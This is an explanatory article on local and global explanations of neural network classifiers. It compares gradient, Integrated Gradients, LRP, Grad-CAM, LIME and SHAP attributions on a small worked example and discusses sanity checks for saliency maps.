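# Local and global explanations of neural network classifiers, and what summary measures show

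## What does it mean to explain one prediction, or a whole classifier?

A neural network classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of several classes. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule it follows, which takes the form of a very large set of numbers. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has about 62 million, according to *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020). A person could inspect all of them and still not know why a given photograph was classified as "dog". Explainable AI, or XAI, develops methods for answering such questions after the fact. Some methods explain one prediction at a time, and others explain the behaviour of the classifier as a whole. Most produce numbers attached to the inputs or to parts of the network. These numbers are harder to interpret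 than they look, partly because "the classifier uses this input" can mean several different things.

### From inputs to class scores

The network receives its input as a list of numbers called features. For a hospital patient, the features might be age, blood pressure and a 1 or 0 for an existing heart condition; for a photograph, they are the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers then pass through a series of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A common function is relu (rectified linear unit), defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), so a negative sum gives an activation of zero and a positive sum stays unchanged.

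Hidden units in the first layer take the features as input, and those in later layers take the activations of the previous layer. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, the same calculation is repeated at every position in the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The whole map then counts as one unit.

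A network learns its weights and biases from training data, which are inputs that someone has already labeled with the correct class. A training algorithm adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores depart from those labels. A network can fit its training data and still fail on new inputs, so its builders measure accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly, on test data not used in training.

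Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a classifier of this kind to count black shapes on a white grid. It has twelve layers and ten classes, one for each count from 1 to 10. They made 100 images for each count, trained the network on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest. It reached 100% accuracy on both sets, which establishes that it counts correctly on such pictures but not how it does so.

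### One input, a region, or the whole set

A local explanation covers one prediction on one input, while a global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will survive. A global method gives age a single importance score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient, so age may be important to one patient's prediction and hardly matter to another's. For images, the usual local explanation is a saliency map, which displays such scores over the image.

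For some models the distinction barely matters. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) points out that in a linear regression the same formula holds for every input. A straight-line approximation to a curved model, by contrast, fits near one point but is unreliable far from it. Relu networks fall in between. Each relu unit is either off, with activation zero, or on, in which case it passes its sum along unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network's score is a linear formula in its inputs, so the input space divides into regions, each with its own formula.

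*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives a simple model with the same property. The model computes a weighted sum of x1 and x2 when x6 is negative, and a weighted sum of x3 and x4 when x6 is positive. For a single input with a negative x6, the formula that applies contains only x1 and x2, but a description of the model over all inputs must also include x3 and x4. Both descriptions are correct, but mistaking one for the other would be misleading.

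*VINE* (2019) introduced the term "regional explanations" for explanations that fall between local and global and cover a sizeable part of the data, arguing that both extremes fail in practice. A data scientist who reads local explanations for ten records out of 100,000 cannot tell how far they generalise, while a global summary is simple because it leaves things out. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version, which divides the input space into non-overlapping regions and computes the explanation separately in each.

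Their toy model, for example, contains the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is +1 or -1 with equal chance. The effect of x1 by itself averages to zero over all inputs, because x2 reverses its sign half the time. Splitting the inputs by the value of x2 recovers the effect, which is 3·x1 in one half and -3·x1 in the other. Largely for this reason, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues treat local and global explanations as the two ends of a continuum, and that seems the better view. Even a global explanation is relative to some set of inputs, so a different hospital or a different collection of photographs may call for a different explanation.

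### Inputs and internal units

Explanations also differ in what they assign scores to. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores the inputs, from component attribution, which scores parts of the network such as single units or layers. Its third category, data attribution, traces a prediction back to training examples. This choice is independent of the one between local and global explanation. For inputs, a saliency map is a local explanation, while an importance score for age across all patients is a global one. For a hidden unit, one can compute its contribution to one patient's prediction or describe it across all the hospital's patients, for instance by its activation entropy, which measures how varied its activations are.

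Explaining a network through its internal units has an added difficulty, because a unit may hold information that has no influence on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes three whole numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i+j, i+j+k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. The first unit encodes i+j perfectly but contributes nothing to the output because its weight is 0.

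The same thing happens in networks that weren't built for the purpose. Huang and Chang's counting network is a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches and carries a separate list of activations for each patch from layer to layer. It also carries one extra list, the CLS token, which gathers evidence about the whole image. Huang and Chang first trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict the count from the activations of a single patch. They then used activation patching, in which they copied activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the predicted count changed.

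In the final layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy from patches containing an object, but swapping those activations did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on such patches, yet swapping activations there could change a prediction of 1 to 2, or 2 to 1. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Results from one network trained on artificial pictures don't show how common this mismatch is elsewhere, but they do show that we can't infer influence on the prediction from decodability alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that one cause may be that activations contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

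### Three meanings of "the classifier uses this input"

The importance of an input is similarly ambiguous. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several notions of importance by stating what would make an input irrelevant under each. Of these, effect, information and accuracy matter most for explaining a classifier.

A feature has an **effect** if changing it while the other features stay fixed changes the output. Let f(x) be the score. Feature j has no effect anywhere if f(x) = f(x') for every pair of inputs x and x' that differ only in feature j. It has no effect locally if this holds in some neighbourhood of a particular x, and no effect at a point if the derivative of f with respect to feature j is zero there. Having no effect anywhere implies having no effect in each neighbourhood, which implies a zero derivative, but neither converse holds. For example, a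 feature can have no effect near one patient's input and still determine the prediction for another patient. The definition of effect depends only on the function and uses no data.

An input carries **information** about the class if knowing it helps predict the class. This is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any trained classifier. The standard measure is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. It can measure what an input provides alone or what it adds when all the other inputs are already known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that an input can be informative in either sense without being informative in the other. Suppose the inputs are two fair coin tosses and the class is whether they differ. Neither toss alone helps predict the class, but once one is known,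 the other determines it. Conversely, a slightly noisy copy of an input that determines the class is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known.

**Accuracy.** The classifier does worse when the input is removed. The result depends heavily on how the input is removed. One option is to keep the trained model and scramble the input's values across examples. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines "model reliance" as the ratio of the loss after scrambling to the loss before, so a value of 2 means the loss doubles and a value of 1 means it stays the same. Raskutti and colleagues instead compare the lowest loss that any model of a given type can reach with the input and without it. The two methods can disagree completely when two inputs are duplicates, because scrambling one may ruin the predictions of a model that depends on it, while a model retrained without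 it would use the other.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example of an input that affects a classifier's score but provides no information about the class on its own. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast against the doctor's instructions. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected reading is therefore 125 both for a diabetic patient who skipped breakfast and for a healthy patient with a carbohydrate intake of 100. A good classifier will correct for carbohydrate intake, so this input affects its score and removing it reduces accuracy, even though carbohydrate intake alone provides no information about who has diabetes. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

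Because of cases like the diabetes example, Haufe and colleagues doubt that it has a clear meaning to say a classifier "uses" an input such as breakfast. Wilming, Budding and colleagues had earlier proposed a firm rule in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), that an input should count as important only if it is statistically related to the class by itself. This guards against the error of a clinician who sees a high score for carbohydrate and concludes that breakfast affects the risk of disease. But in the coin example, the rule would count both coins as unimportant, even though they alone determine the class. Haufe, who also worked on the 2021 proposal, accepts with Martin that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough.

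It seems wiser to choose the meaning according to the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who want to know why the model reached its prediction, with biologists, who want to learn about the process behind the data. Ewald and colleagues add a doctor who wonders whether a biomarker is worth measuring, which is a question about accuracy. Some tools already test for these separately. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), which looks for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, checks each candidate's association with the target in one step and the accuracy lost without it in another. None of the three meanings covers cause and effect in the outside world. For example, treating a symptom may change a classifier's output without changing the disease.

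The common measures correspond to different meanings of "use". Derivative-based saliency maps concern effects near one input. Importance scores that rely on scrambling or retraining concern accuracy, and mutual information concerns information. Activation entropy involves neither the class nor the score, so linking it to use in any of these senses requires separate evidence. Raskutti and colleagues warn that methods should not be benchmarked against one another unless they target the same notion.

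### A small classifier with a known answer

With real networks nobody knows the right explanation in advance, which makes it hard to say which measure has gone wrong. A network small enough to check by hand avoids the problem. It has three inputs. The first two, x1 and x2, are independent, and each equals +1 or -1 with equal chance. The third, x3, is always a copy of x1. The true class is +1 when x1 and x2 agree and -1 when they differ, so this is the coin example in another notation. The network has three hidden units:

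- h1 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1)
- h2 = relu(-x1 - x2 - 1)
- h3 = relu(x1)

The score is 2·h1 + 2·h2 + 0·h3 - 1, and its sign is the predicted class. Only four inputs occur, each with probability one quarter.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
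| -1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The unit h1 is active only when both inputs are +1, and h2 only when both are -1. Either unit lifts the score from -1 to +1. When x1 and x2 differ, both units stay at zero and the score is the constant term, -1. The network is therefore right on every input that can occur, because it detects whether x1 and x2 agree.

The remaining parts are included to create difficult cases. The input x3 is a copy of x1, so it carries the same information about the class, but its weight is zero in every unit. The unit h3 equals 1 when x1 is +1 and 0 when x1 is -1, so x1 can be determined from h3, but the network multiplies h3 by zero. The formulas also give scores for inputs that never occur, such as x1 = 0 or an x3 that differs from x1, and many explanation methods rely on such scores.

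## How does a saliency map explain a single prediction?

Methods differ in the formula they use to compute the numbers in a saliency map, which is usually drawn as a heat map. These numbers are of two broad kinds. Some are slopes, which give the rate at which the score would change if a feature changed slightly. Others are shares, which divide a score, or the difference between two scores, among the features. Researchers often call both "attributions".

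Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a simple financial model to distinguish an input's slope from its share of the prediction. The model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts placed in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra pound adds far more to the predicted capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the predicted capital and the second only 10,000. The slopes are the right numbers for deciding where to put the next pound, while the shares explain where the predicted total comes from. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and shares "global", as does *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and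 Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), but both quantities concern a single prediction, so they are local explanations in the usual sense.

### The gradient

The simplest saliency map consists of slopes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Near a given image, they approximate the score f of a class by a straight-line formula:

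f(x) ≈ w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + constant, where w_i = ∂f/∂x_i at the given image

The list of slopes w_i is the gradient. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute how each weight affects the loss, can also compute these slopes in one backward pass through the network. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its slope, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has three colour channels. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

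Simonyan and colleagues use the raw class score rather than the probability, which the network computes from the scores of all classes. They point out that a class can become more probable just because the scores of other classes fall. A map of the probability would therefore mix each pixel's effect on the class's own score with its effect on the other scores.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman expected the pixels that most affect a class score to lie on the object. They tested this by using saliency maps to draw boxes around objects, although their training data gave no object locations. In the 2013 ImageNet contest, their boxes had an error rate of 46.4% with five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did have location data. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but the pixels a network relies on need not be the ones the object occupies.

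In the small classifier, unit h1 is on and h2 is off at (x1, x2) = (1, 1), so the score nearby is 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 3. The gradient is 2 for x1, 2 for x2 and 0 for x3. At (1, -1) both units are off and the score nearby is the constant -1, so the gradient is 0 for every input. Yet flipping either x1 or x2 changes the predicted class. The gradient is correct, since tiny changes to the inputs don't change the score here, but the map is blank even though the prediction depends entirely on x1 and x2. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs wherever the score is flat around the input.

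Slopes can also differ greatly between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives typical settings of 50 noisy copies, with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. At (1, -1) in the small classifier, the signed average is still zero, because noise pushes x1 + x2 above 1, where both slopes are 2, as often as it pushes it below -1, where both are -2. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes instead gives both inputs a positive number. The drawback, according to Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that the result is no longer the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, as the signed average is.

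### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the value of the feature turns it into something closer to a share:

attribution to feature i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

These products add up exactly to the prediction for a linear model with no constant term, such as the investment model, but usually not for a neural network. At (1, 1) the products are 2 and 2, which add up to 4, while the score is 1. The difference of -3 is the constant in the local formula 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 3, which isn't part of either product. At (1, -1) both products are zero because both slopes are zero.

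Multiplying each slope by its input value does correct the sign. At (-1, -1), both slopes are -2 because raising either input would lower the score. Both products are +2, which correctly shows that both inputs favour the predicted class at their present values.

Images processed this way often look sharper, but that isn't necessarily better. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the input as a filter that has nothing to do with the model, and Ancona and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph. The product also implicitly uses zero as a baseline, so any feature whose value is zero, such as a black pixel or the absence of a heart condition, gets a score of zero even if the network relies on it.

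### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make the standard of comparison explicit. They start from a function of one input, f(x) = 1 - relu(1 - x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x has clearly raised the score from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, therefore collects the slopes along the whole way from a baseline b to the input x. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The attribution to feature i is

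IG_i = (x_i - b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x - b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x - b) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on this line, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by x_i - b_i. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

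The attributions add up to f(x) - f(b), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. In each small step along the line, each feature contributes its slope times the distance it moves to the change in score. Adding up a feature's contributions over all the steps gives its attribution, and the attributions together give the total change. If the computed attributions don't add up to f(x) - f(b), the calculation needs more points. Integrated Gradients therefore explains why an input's score differs from the baseline's, and the explanation can change completely with a different baseline.

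In the small classifier, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through a flat region until halfway, where h1 turns on and both slopes become 2. The average slope for each input is 1, so x1 and x2 each receive 1. These add up to 2, the difference between the score of 1 at (1, 1) and the score of -1 at (0, 0). On the line from the same baseline to (1, -1), neither unit turns on, so the score stays at -1 and both inputs receive 0.

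With a baseline of (-1, -1), the input (1, -1) gets attributions of -2 for x1 and 0 for x2, because only x1 has changed and the score has fallen from 1 to -1. With a baseline of (1, 1), the attributions are 0 for x1 and -2 for x2. Each result is correct for its own baseline, but neither shows that only one input matters.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a neutral prediction. That excludes (0, 0) here, because its score of -1 is as negative as that of any real input, but (0.75, 0.75) and (-0.75, -0.75) both have a score of exactly zero. For the input (1, -1), the first baseline gives x1 an attribution of 1/6 and x2 an attribution of -7/6. The second swaps these values, so both attributions change sign.

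For photographs, they prefer a black baseline because they take black to signal the absence of objects. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and favour a blurred or average image. The formula supports their concern, since a pixel that equals its baseline value has x_i - b_i = 0 and gets zero attribution. Huang and Chang's network counts black shapes, so a black baseline would give zero attribution to every pixel of those shapes.

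A variant called Expected Gradients averages over many baselines taken from the data. With the four possible inputs of the small classifier as baselines, x1 and x2 each receive 1/2 at (1, 1) and -1/2 at (1, -1). This is the first result so far that treats both inputs as contributing to both predictions.

The straight line is also a choice. Going from (-1, -1) to (1, 1) by changing x1 and then x2 gives x1 an attribution of -2 and x2 an attribution of +2, while the straight line gives both 0. Both paths give the same total because it depends only on the end points. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal attributions.

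### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score without following a path through input space. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start at the output, whose "relevance" they set equal to the score. Each unit then passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If unit i has activation a_i and a connection of weight w_ik to unit k, then unit k passes back to it

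R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk

where the sum runs over all units h that feed unit k. A unit adds up what it receives from the layer above and repeats the step, until the relevance reaches the inputs. The total stays the same from layer to layer. The method needs no derivatives, so it also works for units whose output jumps.

At (1, 1) in the small classifier, h1 is the only hidden unit that contributes to the output. It receives the whole relevance of 1 and passes 1/2 to x1 and 1/2 to x2. At (1, -1) no hidden unit contributes, so the formula divides zero by zero.

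Bach and colleagues avoid such breakdowns by adding a small constant ε to the size of the denominator. In this version, the denominator is the unit's full sum, including its bias, so biases absorb part of the relevance. With a negligible ε, the output's sum at (1, 1) is 2 - 1 = 1, so h1 receives 1·2/1 = 2. The sum for h1 is 1 + 1 - 1 = 1, so x1 and x2 each receive 2·1/1 = 2. The inputs receive 4 in total, and the biases absorb -3. At (1, -1), the output's bias absorbs all the relevance and the inputs receive zero.

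These numbers equal gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε version of LRP always gives that result in networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU. Sarpong and Commey limit the equivalence to networks without biases, but it also holds for the small classifier, which has biases, provided the denominators include them.

LRP has therefore given two answers for the same prediction, either 1/2 and 1/2 or 2 and 2. Bach and colleagues explicitly define LRP as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy, so readers can't tell from the label "LRP" alone which rule produced a heat map.

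The treatment of biases may also explain a disagreement in the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions, which they call implementation invariance. They report that LRP fails, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the verdict, while one of Sarpong and Commey's tables credits LRP's standard rules with the property. The test case consists of these two networks:

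- relu(relu(x1) - 1 - relu(x2))
- relu(relu(x1 - 1) - relu(x2))

The two networks always give the same output. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the proportional rule without biases assigns the inputs 1.5 and -0.5 in the first network but 2 and -1 in the second. With biases in the denominators, it assigns 3 and -1 in both. Whether the rule explains equivalent networks the same way therefore seems to depend on whether the denominators include the biases.

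DeepLIFT, a related method, passes back each activation's difference from its baseline value instead of the activation itself. With baseline (0, 0), it assigns 1 to each input at (1, 1), the same result as Integrated Gradients, but in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well in most of their tests, but not in recurrent networks that multiply activations together.

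### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps are often speckled, and maps for different classes can look almost alike. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead. Its feature maps respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, but still record where in the image they occur. Write A_k(i, j) for the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z for the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, its average slope, and then adds up the weighted maps:

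α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂f/∂A_k(i, j)

L(i, j) = relu(Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

The ReLU removes regions that count against the chosen class. These regions often belong to other objects. For VGG, a widely used image classifier, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The enlarged map shows roughly where the network has found features that raise the class's score. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the matching animal, but neither shows which details led the network to a particular breed.

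Grad-CAM doesn't divide the score, so its values don't have to add up to it. Averaging the slopes can also remove a feature map that affects the score. Suppose a map has two positions with activations 3 and 1 and slopes +1 and -1. The average slope is zero, so the map drops out, although its first position raises the score and its second lowers it. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies slopes and activations position by position and gets 3 and -1. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, says the only justification for the averaging step is that it works in practice.

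Grad-CAM works fairly well for finding objects. On ImageNet photographs, boxes based on Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5% for the network's top prediction, against 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients in the same network. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the original formula, but as part of training, penalising a classifier when its Grad-CAM map differs from a mask of relevant regions that a second network learns.

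### LIME

Other methods treat the classifier as a black box and measure only how its score changes when the input is altered. The simplest, occlusion, covers part of the image with a grey square, records the fall in the score, and repeats this across the image. In the small classifier at (1, 1), setting either input to zero lowers the score from 1 to -1, so occlusion gives each input an attribution of 2. Setting both to zero still lowers the score by only 2, so the two attributions count the same loss twice.

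LIME alters many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. It describes each altered input by a mask z, in which z_i is 1 if feature i keeps its value and 0 if some replacement takes its place. For images, a feature in this sense is usually a patch rather than a pixel. LIME then looks for the linear formula

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1·z_1 + … + φ_d·z_d

that comes closest to the classifier's scores. It minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(altered input) - g(z))², plus a penalty that keeps the formula short. The weight π(z) is larger for altered inputs that resemble the original. The coefficients φ_i are the attributions, and they show which features a simple imitation of the classifier would rely on in this neighbourhood.

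LIME's explanation depends on how the neighbourhood is defined. At (1, 1), with zero as the replacement value and no penalty, the score is 1 when both x1 and x2 are present and -1 otherwise. If all masks have equal weight, the best linear formula gives x1 and x2 coefficients of 1 each. If the weight halves with every feature removed, the coefficients become 4/3. At (1, -1), the coefficients are zero under either weighting, because replacing inputs by zero never changes the score. Like the gradient, LIME can miss a feature in a flat region if its altered inputs all stay inside that region.

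### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion counted the loss twice because x1 and x2 act together. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with joint effects by averaging over orders. Start with all features absent, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change in the score when it arrives. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders. For d features it equals

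φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(d - |S| - 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of features that don't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The term v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The values add up to the score with all features present minus the score with none.

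A network can't run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a definition. SHAP, the family of methods Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, usually fills in the absent features with values sampled from the data and averages the resulting scores. These values are usually sampled independently of the features that are present.

For the small classifier, the average score is 0 when no inputs are known. It is still 0 when only x1 is known, because x2 is equally likely to agree or differ, and the same holds when only x2 is known. When both are known, the score is x1·x2, which is +1 if they agree and -1 if they differ. Whichever of x1 and x2 comes second in an order therefore gets all the credit. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of x1·x2/2, and x3 has a value of 0. At (1, 1), x1 and x2 each get 1/2, and at (1, -1) they each get -1/2. These values are the same as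 Integrated Gradients averaged over the four inputs.

The value of zero for x3 depends on how the absent features are sampled. If they are instead sampled conditional on the present features, x1 can be inferred from x3, so x3 receives x1·x2/6 even though the network does not use it. This is one of several problems that correlated inputs cause.

Exact calculation requires the score for every subset of the features, which becomes impractical beyond about 20 of them. KernelSHAP estimates the values with LIME's regression, without the penalty and with a particular weight for a mask that keeps m of the d features:

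π(z) = (d - 1) / [C(d, m)·m·(d - m)]

Here C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m features from d. The weight is infinite when m is 0 or d, so the linear formula must match the score exactly in those two cases. Using all masks gives the exact Shapley values, but in practice the method uses a sample of the masks.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full 1 and x2 nothing. Shapley values give each 1/2, because neither can raise the minimum alone. They admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Their stronger objection is that Shapley values use mixtures of the input and the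 baseline that may look like nothing in the training data, though points on the straight line can be just as unfamiliar.

### What a report of attributions should disclose

The table collects the results for the small classifier. Each pair gives the numbers for x1 and x2, and x3 receives zero throughout.

| Method | At (1, 1) | At (1, -1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
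| LRP, biases included | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| LRP, biases left out | 1/2, 1/2 | undefined |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (-1, -1) | 0, 0 | -2, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged over the four inputs | 1/2, 1/2 | -1/2, -1/2 |
| LIME, zero replacement, equal weights | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values, independent sampling | 1/2, 1/2 | -1/2, -1/2 |

None of these numbers is a miscalculation. Real networks produce similar conflicts: Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace such conflicts to five choices, which are often left unstated:

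- what it means for a feature to be absent;
- which baseline or reference data the input is compared with;
- which path leads from the baseline to the input;
- which altered inputs the method tries;
- which rule passes relevance back through the network.

Two methods that differ in these choices can give different results for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for any study that reports attributions. The first seven items specify the calculation, and the table applies them to the Shapley values above.

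| What to disclose | For the small classifier |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | The three-unit network and its raw score |
| The features, any grouping, and how the display treats them | x1, x2 and x3 separately, with signs kept |
| The baseline or reference data | The four possible inputs, equally likely |
| The meaning of absence, or the way inputs are altered | Absent inputs sampled independently of the present ones |
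| The path, or the choice of subsets | All eight subsets of the three inputs |
| The mathematical properties that hold | Values add up to the score minus its average; an input with no effect gets zero |
| Approximation error and randomness | None, since the calculation is exact |

The remaining three items concern evidence. A study should report whether the attributions change when the network's weights or the training labels are randomised, give at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and name the known problems that apply. For the small classifier, one such problem is that x3 copies x1, so sampling them independently creates inputs that otherwise never occur.

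Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, not an accepted standard, and few published heat maps could satisfy all of it. The first five items seem hard to do without, because changing any one of them can change the numbers even if the network and the input stay the same. They needn't take much space. The sample entry for an image classifier specifies the score before conversion to a probability, individual pixels as features, a baseline blurred over 30 pixels, and a straight path with 200 steps.

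## Does a saliency map show what the network used?

A saliency map is faithful if it matches what drives the network's output, and a correctly calculated map may still not be faithful. Nobody has the correct map for a real network, so researchers use indirect tests. They scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes, or they delete the highest-ranked pixels and measure how much accuracy drops. Several popular methods have done badly on these tests, but the tests also have flaws.

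### Scrambling the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It involves no classifier or training, yet its output can look very similar to a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warned that a map can therefore look convincing without showing anything about the network. They devised two tests to catch such maps.

In one test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the output down, and also one at a time. In the other test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A large enough network can memorise shuffled labels, and theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training images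 while doing no better than chance on new ones. If a map hardly changes in either test, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

The tests covered Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient sets negative values to zero at each relu on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same however many layers had random weights. For an X-ray of a child's skeleton, the map from a network trained to estimate the child's age was almost indistinguishable from that of an untrained one.

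In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. With the signs kept, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to multiplying by the input, which preserves the picture even when the gradient is random.

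The small classifier shows why the sign matters. At (1, 1), gradient times input gives x1 and x2 an attribution of 2 each. Suppose the randomisation changes the output weight of h1 from 2 to -2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Both attributions become -2, but a heat map of their absolute values stays the same.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can also stay the same because of the images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to the digit, and a good method would then produce similar maps for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, they placed a shape next to a digit and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. In another, they paired photographs,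 such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the class. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

Their evidence is mostly example maps, so it doesn't establish how reliable Guided Backpropagation is. But it does refute the general claim that the method's maps are independent of the network. The results also depend on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

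Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. Several of them helped develop LRP and so had a stake in the matter, but the objection is mathematical. SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look, is close to zero for unrelated noise, so a method that produced fresh random noise each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success on the test.

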